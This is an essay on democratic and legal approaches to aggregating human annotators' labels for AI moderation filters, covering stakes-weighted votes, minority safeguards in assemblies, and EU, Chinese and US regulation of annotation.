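Brighouse and Fleurbaey's best argument for weighting votes by stakes is a simple theorem. Suppose eight members of group A each lose one unit of wellbeing if a comment is removed, and two members of group B each lose five if it stays up. With equal votes, the comment stays up by eight to two. If votes count in proportion to what each person stands to gain or lose, removal wins by ten to eight, and it also has the greater total benefit. They prove that, with any number of people and options, votes weighted this way select the option with the greatest total benefit, and their measure of total benefit can give priority to people who are worse off.

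The theorem requires everyone to vote in their own interests. It also requires a separate measure of the stakes for every pair of options, so B's extra weight would apply to comments about B but not to comments about football. Commenters whose posts the site removes also have a stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to measure how much a decision affects a person's life, not how strongly the person feels about it. That rules out giving extra weight to whoever complains the loudest, but there is no standard way to show that a filter matters six times as much to one group as to another.

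Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also want to weight votes by how much a decision affects each person. In their example, three people vote on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different person and very little to the other two. Each person loses the vote they care about if all votes count equally, but wins it if votes are weighted. They argue that weighting votes this way gives people more control over their own lives.

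They reject a rival proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they choose. For a filter, nobody would then have to estimate B's stakes, because B annotators could use most of their influence on comments about B and little on comments about football. But a group that suffers abuse every day would use up its influence faster than a group that seldom does.

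Ordinary elections give some extra weight to people with more at stake, because people who don't care can stay at home. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that a 40% minority with a lot at stake can beat a 60% majority if enough of the majority don't vote, which here means more than a third of them. A citizens' assembly largely removes this effect by filling its seats in proportion to the population and often paying members to attend.

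### When people set one another's voting power

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a project in which people discussed how much each group's votes should count and researchers built the answer into an algorithm. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. Shops and other donors offer it surplus food. Its staff choose an organisation, such as a food pantry, to receive each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. Staff often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

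The project had 23 participants from four groups: staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant first chose between two possible recipients 40 to 50 times, based on facts such as travel time and the poverty rate in the area. Software used these choices to learn how much weight the participant gave to each factor. Many participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who compared their own rules with the ones the software had learned, 10 preferred the learned ones.

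For each donation, every participant's model ranked all eligible organisations, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. The researchers chose this rule partly because it is simple and partly because it works well even when the models of what people want are imperfect. Participants liked it, though three found it hard to think of an alternative.

But the researchers did ask participants how much each group's votes should count. Five people, including at least one from each group, discussed this in a one-hour workshop, and the researchers interviewed others about it. *WeBuildAI* reports that all but one thought a group's influence should depend on its role. The table compares the average of their proposals with the shares the groups would have had if every participant's model had counted equally.

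| Group | Models | Share with equal votes | Share participants proposed | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

Participants gave staff the most influence because staff run the service and know the whole system. They gave recipients some influence because the system depends on recipients accepting the food, and volunteers some because volunteers deal with both donors and recipients. Nearly everyone, including donors, ranked donors last or tied for last, because donors have no part in the process after the food leaves their premises.

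The donors' answers show that people will sometimes vote to reduce their own power. The result is less encouraging for minorities, because the smallest group, which got the most influence, already ran the service. Participants mostly rewarded knowledge, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey think technical expertise should not earn anyone extra votes, because knowing more doesn't entitle a person to represent other people's interests. Experts can have influence by persuading others.

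The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually know nothing about how the food reaches them, and that the nonprofit didn't have their contact details. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white, which Lee and colleagues say reflects Pittsburgh's volunteers and nonprofit staff. One volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors she thought most important.

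The researchers tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the staff's. The median organisation would have received four donations in five months instead of two. Donations would have gone to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median trip would have been slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. These are improvements, but without a test of the same models with equal votes, nobody can tell how much the 46-24-19-11 vote split contributed to them.

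It may not have contributed much, since participants wanted similar things. They all gave priority to poorer areas and disagreed mainly about how to balance need against distance. Lee and colleagues say they still need to find out what happens when opinions are polarised, as they often are about harassment.

### When the same rule decides thousands of cases

How often each group loses under a fixed rule depends on how the rule combines the groups' views. Suppose a site ranks reported comments so that moderators read the worst first. It scores each comment on how insulting and how misleading it is, and each group has its own view of how much each should count.

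An arrow on a graph can represent the weights a group gives to the two features, with one axis for each feature. Doubling both weights lengthens the arrow but doesn't change how the group ranks comments, so only the arrow's direction matters. If comments are spread evenly in all directions, the angle between two groups' arrows determines how often they disagree about which of two comments is worse. They never disagree if the arrows point the same way, disagree about half of all pairs if the arrows are at right angles, and disagree about every pair if the arrows point in opposite directions.

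Averaging the groups' weights, the obvious way to combine their views, can give a minority less influence than its share of the voters. Suppose group A makes up 80% of the voters and group B 20%, and their weight vectors are at right angles. The average is then 14 degrees from A's vector and 76 degrees from B's, so B gets its way in only 14/90, or 16%, of the disputes. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that this shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge.

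*The End Justifies the Mean* proposes averaging the directions instead. This "angular mean" is the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows, counting each group by its size. With the arrows at right angles, it lies *x* degrees from A's arrow, where *x* minimises

0.8*x*² + 0.2(90 − *x*)²

The answer is *x* = 18, a fifth of the way from A to B, so B wins a fifth of the disputes.

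| Share of pairs on which A and B disagree | Disputes B wins, averaging weights | Disputes B wins, averaging directions |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 18% | 20% |
| Half | 16% | 20% |
| Five sixths | 6% | 20% |
| All | 0% | 20% |

The paper proves a more general result for any number of groups and features. It calls a rule proportional if each group, on average over time, agrees with a share of the rule's pairwise rankings at least as large as the group's share of the voters. The angular mean always meets this standard when the items are spread evenly in all directions, and it also met it in tests with other distributions.

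That standard is weaker than it sounds, because it counts every pair, not just the disputed ones. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the voters, agrees with the majority on about 90% of pairs, and loses on all the rest. The rule still counts as proportional. If the agreed pairs are about spam and the disputed ones are about slurs, the group would have good reason to complain. An assembly should therefore ask what share of disputes each group wins.

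The choice of average also matters little when people mostly agree. In the food donation data, every method the researchers tried easily met the standard. The methods differed when the researchers kept only the two features people disagreed about most. With only those features, in data on who should receive a donated kidney, averaging weights gave the worst-served person only 0.3 times the agreement they were entitled to, while the angular mean gave at least 3.3 times.

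No fixed scoring rule of this kind can guarantee every group its share in every batch of comments, though the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger. A more flexible method does better by reducing a group's influence each time it helps to choose a comment. But a comment's place in the queue then depends on which other comments arrive with it, which is hard to explain to the person who reported it.

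People can also exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues show that a majority acting as a bloc can cancel out the minority's effect on the average by reporting more extreme weights than it believes in. When neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. The angular mean has the same weakness. If the two arrows are at right angles, A can get exactly the direction it wants by reporting one 22.5 degrees further from B's. Lee and colleagues think that individuals could hardly benefit from such tactics, because each person's model affects many decisions that nobody can foresee, but this argument is less reassuring about an organised campaign.

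Choosing one voter at random to decide each case would remove the incentive to exaggerate. Saunders considers this procedure both democratic and egalitarian in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*. B would decide about a fifth of the cases, but the site could remove one comment and publish an identical one, and few users would accept that.

### What the safeguards cost

Better averages help only if the assembly adopts them. The table shows how a proposal to give B extra weight would fare under different voting procedures, assuming all B members vote for it.

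| How the assembly of 160 decides | Votes needed from A's |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 65 of 144 (45%) |
| Simple majority, with B's seats doubled to 32 | 49 of 128 (38%) |
| Two-thirds majority | 91 of 144 (63%) |
| Simple majority, with a veto for B | 65 of 144 (45%) |

Reserved seats are the only one of these safeguards that makes the proposal easier to pass. They also add members who can describe what abuse is like. Including a group can make a difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965. But group B would still have only a fifth of the seats, group A would be underrepresented, and the organisers would have to decide who belongs to group B before the assembly met.

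Members of affected groups could also meet separately before the main debate to compare experiences and draft a proposal. Feffer and colleagues favour deliberation that gives disadvantaged communities a real voice, rather than just passing disagreements through a formula. A separate meeting costs little and can reveal disagreements within the group. But it gives B no extra votes, and members may return less willing to compromise.

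A supermajority requirement protects whatever rule is already in place. If that rule is majority vote, the requirement makes B's position worse. It becomes useful to B once B has extra weight, because 16 B's and 38 A's could then block an attempt to remove that weight. Even so, *When Should the Majority Rule?* notes that supermajority rules protect the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights.

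A veto is stronger. If any rule about comments on B needs the approval of most B members, eight people, or 5% of the assembly, can block it. Several groups with vetoes could make any change impossible, and a veto can't create a better rule. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) accepts that democracies need some limits on majorities to protect rights and the democratic process, but warns against institutions that systematically let partisan minorities thwart or rule over majorities. A veto covering only changes that would reduce B's existing protection would avoid some of these problems.

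Some protections could be rights that no vote can remove, such as a guarantee that the site will always take down threats of violence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that basic liberties rest on the same principle as a fair vote, because nobody else has a comparable stake in what a person thinks or whether someone beats them. They therefore don't see such rights as limits on democracy. But someone has to interpret these rights, possibly the company itself, and a badly written right is hard to correct. Rights also work best for clear cases. An engineer can't work out from a right to be free of abuse whether B's labels should count twice or three times as much, and that right will often conflict with someone else's right to speak.

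The most promising combination is probably to give minorities separate meetings and reserved seats while the assembly sets the rule, then require a supermajority to remove any protection it adopts.

### Whether groups have a view of their own

The calculations so far assume that all B members agree. If only ten of the 16 B members support extra weight, the proposal needs 71 A votes instead of 65.

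Ali and colleagues measured agreement within demographic groups in their study of chatbot answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much people disagree about the same item with how much they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than if the ratings were shuffled at random. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.35 among White and 0.44 among Black participants, and 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Women therefore disagreed with one another 62% as much as they would have by chance.

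Some of this disagreement may be carelessness, and each answer had only about three ratings, so the figure of 0.38 for women doesn't show exactly how far they share a view. Still, agreement within these groups is low. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.44 for everyone in a dataset on politeness, as high as the highest figure within any of these groups.

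A more direct test is whether people agree more with their own group than with outsiders. *GRASP* (2023) reports this as a ratio, with values above 1 meaning more agreement inside the group. The ratio ranged from 0.60 to 1.19 across ten groups, each defined by one of two regions and either an age range or a gender. In five of them, members agreed less with each other than with outsiders.

Group averages can still differ a lot. In the study of sexist tweets where demographics explained little of the overall variation, Black annotators' odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of White annotators (*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*). If a White annotator had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator would have about an 85% chance. The gap would be small for tweets that were clearly sexist or clearly not.

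Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for comments that split annotators into opposing camps and tested whether demographic groups explained the split. Gender and race consistently explained part of it across four datasets. But in the two datasets with only five or six ratings per comment, some comments had splits that no grouping of the annotators could fully explain. Pooling comments can also hide group differences, because they cancel out if women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic. They estimate that a reliable test needs no more than about 20 annotators per comment, which is still far more than most projects use.

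If B's deserve more say because the filter affects them more, they deserve it whether or not they agree with one another, just as tenants can deserve a say over their building without having a common opinion about it. But if the extra weight is meant to protect B's from repeated defeat, it matters how much they agree. When B's are evenly split, half of them are on the winning side, so the group as a whole hasn't lost. An assembly should therefore check that B's tend to lose together before adopting this kind of protection.

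### Who defines the groups

An assembly can protect only the groups that a dataset records. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, gave no information about annotators' demographics. Among the rest, age and gender were two of the most common details, each recorded in 33 datasets. Only six datasets recorded sexual orientation, and seven recorded experience with the subject, social media or online abuse. An assembly that voted to give gay annotators extra weight could apply that decision to very few of these datasets.

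Dividing annotators into finer categories soon leaves few people in each. The survey by Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 annotators but 2,535 combinations of characteristics, or about seven people per combination. Researchers often drop the small groups. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), for instance, analyses only the ten largest combinations of three characteristics. That makes sense for statistics, but a public body that did the same would exclude some of the people who most need protection.

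Many people also belong to more than one protected group. Suppose an assembly gives women's labels a weight of 2 and Black annotators' labels a weight of 3. A Black woman's label could count 6 times if the weights are multiplied, 4 times if the increases above 1 are added, or 3 times if only the higher weight applies. Multiplying gives a few people a lot of influence and magnifies their mistakes. Using only the higher weight gives her label the same weight as a Black man's, even when the comment is an insult aimed at Black women. With reserved jury seats, the assembly would have to decide whether she can fill a woman's seat, a Black person's seat, or both at once.

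One alternative is to give weight to experience instead of identity, since people who have been harassed have a stake in a harassment filter. Asking annotators about their experience of harassment instead of their race or sexual orientation may also raise fewer legal problems. But a site would have to trust their answers, and it would miss people who had left because of the abuse.

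## What regulators and standards bodies can set

A site must know which annotators belong to a group before it can give that group's labels extra weight, and European law restricts what the site may record about annotators. Public authorities therefore already affect label aggregation rules, mostly by accident. A regulator that wanted to do so deliberately could make developers disclose their rule, require a certain process for choosing one, set limits on the results, or prescribe the rule itself.

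Standards bodies can do some of what regulators do. These organisations, often private, publish agreed technical methods. Companies usually follow the methods voluntarily, but a law can give the methods more force. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers.

### What an inspector could check

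| Power | Jury composition | Minority weighting | Hard or soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Do the published seats match the company's records? | Do the published weights reproduce the training targets? | Do the training files hold single labels or percentages? |
| Process | Did the company consult the groups concerned? | Did it record its reasons for the weight? | Did it test both kinds of target? |
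| Limits | Does each protected group have its minimum share? | Does any group lose too many disputes? | Do disputed comments reach a moderator? |
| Prescription | Are the seats the required ones? | Is the weight the required one? | Is the target the required kind? |

Disclosure is easy to verify if the developer has kept every annotator's label. Suppose a company says it counts each B label four times and trains on soft targets. For the comment that two of eight A's and both B's called toxic, an inspector should find a target of 0.625 in the training file. A target of 0.4 would mean the company had counted everyone equally. If the company kept only the final labels, nobody can check its claim, so a regulator that requires companies to disclose the rule would also have to require them to keep the individual labels.

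Companies can more easily meet process requirements in form only. Minutes and invitations can prove that a company consulted disabled users about jury seats, but not that it was willing to change its plans.

To check a limit, such as a ban on any group losing more than two-thirds of disputes, the inspector needs a large sample of comments labelled by enough people from each group. A group that loses exactly two-thirds of all disputes has about a 5% chance of losing 75 or more in a random sample of 100. With a sample of that size, the inspector could detect a filter under which a group loses nine disputes in ten, but couldn't reliably tell a loss rate of 70% from the permitted 67%.

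A prescribed aggregation rule is simple to check, but a fixed weight per annotator gives group B less influence in datasets with more annotators from group A. A limit on how often group B can lose disputes would protect it equally in every dataset.

Inspectors also need to know the site's decision threshold, because a high one can make the weights irrelevant.

### What European law requires

Article 10, the AI Act's main provision on labelling, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Developers must use suitable practices for preparing their data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". "Aggregation" here probably refers to combining data in general, but a label aggregation rule fits the list either way. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, make the data as free of errors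 as possible, and describe their labelling procedures in documents that authorities can inspect.

Article 10 doesn't mention disagreement between annotators. A developer could probably comply by using majority vote, soft targets or a jury, as long as it could defend its choice.

The article does not apply yet either. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore keep its old labels for years.

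The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include comment moderation. It does include uses in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires larger platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. But an error rate depends on whose judgement counts as correct. If a filter leaves up the ten-annotator comment, that decision is correct under majority vote but an error under a half-and-half jury. Two platforms' error rates are therefore not comparable unless both disclose how they combined the labels in their test data.

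Separate EU rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, developers releasing new models have had to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Most must also document the training process, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The method of combining annotators' preferences is plausibly one of those choices, but the public sees only the summary, which doesn't have to explain the method.

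The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus also puts the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. AI Office officials can enter business premises, copy data, question staff and order a company to explain its system. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

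An official investigating a large platform could therefore copy its label files, but couldn't order the platform to abandon majority vote on the grounds that the method treats a minority unfairly. The AI Office can enforce only the obligations in the Act, and the Act has none on how to combine labels for a comment filter.

### China's rule for disagreement

China regulates annotation more directly. The government's 2023 measures on generative AI require developers to write clear, specific and workable annotation rules, train their annotators, assess the quality of the labels and check a sample for accuracy. Developers also have to explain their annotation rules to the authorities during an inspection, but they don't have to disclose them to the public.

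A national standard in force since November 2025 covers disagreement over labels, which the measures don't address. *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), issued by China's market regulator (SAMR) and its standards agency, gives the final decision to an arbitrator when several annotators label an item differently or there is a dispute about it. If the arbitrator doesn't approve a result, the company must discard the item or have it relabelled. It must also keep a record of the arbitration.

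This is a label aggregation rule that produces hard targets. Its effect on the ten-annotator comment depends on who arbitrates. If the company picked one of the ten at random for each dispute, the labels would match the soft targets on average. If the same person settled every dispute, that person would decide a large share of the labels wherever annotators often disagree.

The standard doesn't require the arbitrator to give reasons or to belong to the group that a comment is about. Inspectors compare the arbitration records with the platform's logs to check that an arbitrator settled the disputes, but this doesn't show whether the decisions were fair. The 2024 draft barred anyone from holding more than one role in the same task, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The final text only stops the same person from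 labelling and reviewing, so an annotator could apparently arbitrate a dispute about their own label.

An earlier industry standard, CESA's *Code of practice for data annotation of machine learning* (2019), takes a similar approach. When several people label the same item, software or a person selects the "most correct" result. Both standards assume that a correct label exists, which is reasonable when labelling a tumour scan but often not when judging whether a comment is insulting.

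The 2025 standard is officially a recommendation, but a developer that wants to register a chatbot may not feel free to ignore it or its companion standard on AI safety. According to CSET's translation of the companion standard, that standard supports the registration of AI services able to shape public opinion, and companies may use the two standards together.

### Standards in the United States and Britain

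The clearest American example is the Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies that use several clinicians' readings of scans to test software that finds disease. It recommends that the companies describe how they combined the readings and take account of inconsistencies between the clinicians. The guidance isn't binding, but it calls for information that Perspective's users never had. In 2021, the agency and regulators from Britain and Canada published vaguer principles, under which developers should use the best available methods to create their reference data and should understand its limitations.

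The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is working on a broader standard for public documentation of AI. The draft in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is voluntary and covers datasets and models, but not complete systems or components that process a model's output. It probably wouldn't cover a site's decision threshold, so a company could document its labels thoroughly without disclosing the threshold used to decide which comments stay up. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had asked NIST for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems (CADE, *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*).

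### Whether a developer may weight labels by group

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation bans processing data about people's race, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse a request from an employer. The ban does not cover sex or age, so a developer can record them on the same terms as other personal data.

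The Digital Omnibus widened another exception in July 2026. The AI Act's original text let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this to other AI systems, which would include comment filters. For these systems, the processing must be strictly necessary, and the bias must be likely to cause prohibited discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

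The exception's conditions make it hard to use for group weighting. A developer can't use sensitive data if other data would be enough, so it can't rely on the exception to ask annotators about their race if asking about their experience of harassment works as well. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, but a jury needs data on its members' groups for as long as it decides comments. The developer also can't share the data with other parties, which makes it hard to buy labels from an outside firm with each annotator's religion attached. A developer that calculated its weights once, retrained its model and then deleted the data would have a stronger case for using the exception.

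It is also unclear what counts as bias. Extra weight for B looks like a correction if a filter misses much of the abuse aimed at B. But an assembly might give B half the influence because it thinks the people most affected should have more say. That is a political choice, and Article 4a doesn't obviously cover it.

Even a developer that collects the data lawfully might break discrimination law by weighting labels by race, sex or religion. Much of that law protects people as workers or customers. An annotator whose label counts for less still gets the same pay, so a court might see the lower weight either as a worse condition of work or as no disadvantage at all. Turning annotators away because the remaining places are reserved for another group is legally riskier. In the United States, an 1866 civil rights law bans racial discrimination in contracts, including contracts with freelancers.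 European and British law permit some "positive action" to make up for disadvantage, but generally not automatic preference in hiring.

In the United States, public control could make it legally harder to weight annotators' labels by race or sex. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments but not private companies, so it wouldn't apply if a company decided by itself to count Black annotators' labels twice. If a regulator ordered the company to do it, courts would apply their strictest test, which the Supreme Court used in 2023 to reject race-conscious admissions at two universities. Weights based on sex would face a somewhat easier test.

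No court seems to have ruled on weighted labels under any of these laws, so lawyers can only argue by analogy. Weights based on experience of harassment would probably be legally safer than weights based on race, unless a court decided that the developer was using experience of harassment as a proxy for race.

### The case for leaving it to regulators

A regulator can bind every company in its market, while a collective constitution exercise binds at most the company that runs it. A regulator can also hire specialists, and the AI Office may appoint outside experts and auditors.

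The best argument for regulation is probably about authority. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues observe in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) that companies often make the key decisions about AI models' values opaquely and with too little public input. In a democracy, by contrast, laws ideally come from open and accountable institutions. They propose designing AI systems to follow such laws as a minimum, not a complete answer. This reasoning supports legal limits on what an aggregation rule may do to a group more strongly than it supports a single compulsory rule.

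They also point out that someone has to decide which country's law applies to a system. It could be the law of the place where the system operates, where its developer is based, or where the people it affects live. A global platform would face this question as soon as two countries set different limits.

### The case against

Companies have a strong influence on standards. About 40 organisations drafted the Chinese annotation standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Ant Group, along with universities and police research bodies. None appears to represent annotators or users. NIST reports that the calls it heard for standard documentation came most notably from industry, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) told the agency it strongly supports "industry-led" voluntary standards. Companies should be included because they know a lot about annotation, but people who object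 to a company's labels rarely have staff to send to committee meetings.

Regulation is also slow. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its data rules will first apply more than three years later. The European Union blames the delay partly on standards that weren't ready. EU leaders called the changes technical simplifications, but many civil society organisations disagreed, according to the European Disability Forum's briefing on the new law (EDF, 2026).

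Research can overtake a prescribed method in that time. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, 2023) argued for keeping annotators' different perspectives, even in supposedly objective tasks such as medical decisions. Two years later, the Chinese standard directed companies to settle disagreements with one final label. A regulator that sets limits on results avoids much of this problem, because developers can change their method without waiting for a new rule.

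The most serious objection is that a government can dictate how to label dissent by the same means it uses for insults. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* describes the companion safety standard as mainly an attempt to stop content the Communist Party finds objectionable, which includes bullying and hate speech but also criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The annotation standard gives companies a strong reason to enforce the official line, because they must throw out a whole batch of data if more than 5% of its safety labels fail verification.

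American courts would probably resist that kind of control, and they have resisted much milder measures. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably violated free speech by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Even a duty to disclose an aggregation rule for comments might therefore not survive a challenge, though a company's label for a tumour would be much easier to regulate.

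### Public comments and assemblies

Regulators already commonly consult the public before setting rules. Under the American process, called notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone can respond in writing, and the agency must answer the significant points. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored those points. NIST invited comments on its documentation draft in a similar way, although the draft isn't a regulation.

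Anyone can submit a public comment, but most people who do have a professional interest. In the organ network's kidney exercise, hospital staff far outnumbered members of the general public. An assembly drawn by lot represents the public much better, and its members have time to learn what a soft target is. Public comment is better at finding mistakes, because a notice could reach someone who knows that a proposed test would misread a dialect, while an assembly of 160 people may not include anyone who does.

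An assembly could set principles, and a regulator could check whether companies follow them. Suppose the assembly decides that no group should lose more than two-thirds of disputes about abuse aimed at it, and that a person should read any comment on which the groups sharply disagree. The regulator drafts a test, including a definition of "sharply", and publishes it for public feedback. Some assembly members then return to confirm that the test reflects what they meant, a step that OpenAI left out when it turned participants' preferences into changes to its Model Spec.

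Next, the regulator pays annotators from each group to label a large set of new comments. It keeps the comments secret so that companies can't train on them, and runs every large platform's filter on them. A company may use majority vote, a jury or any other method, as long as its filter passes and disputed comments reach a moderator. The regulator publishes the results, and a new assembly reviews the limits every few years.

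This arrangement keeps officials from deciding which insults are acceptable, but only if they can't quietly rewrite the assembly's principles while drafting the test. It also needs a legal basis, because a regulator is legally expected to use its own judgement and so generally can't promise to adopt whatever an assembly decides. Parliament could give the assembly's limits legal force, or require the regulator to adopt them or publish its reasons for refusing.

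The EU already has a narrower route. When the AI Office investigates a company, the company can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding and enforce with fines. A company could commit to an assembly's limits this way if following them would bring it into compliance with the AI Act. The Act has no requirements for comment filters that such a commitment could help meet. It would be better to try this route with a recruitment tool that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, because from December 2027 the tool's developer will have to check the labels for discriminatory bias and correct it.
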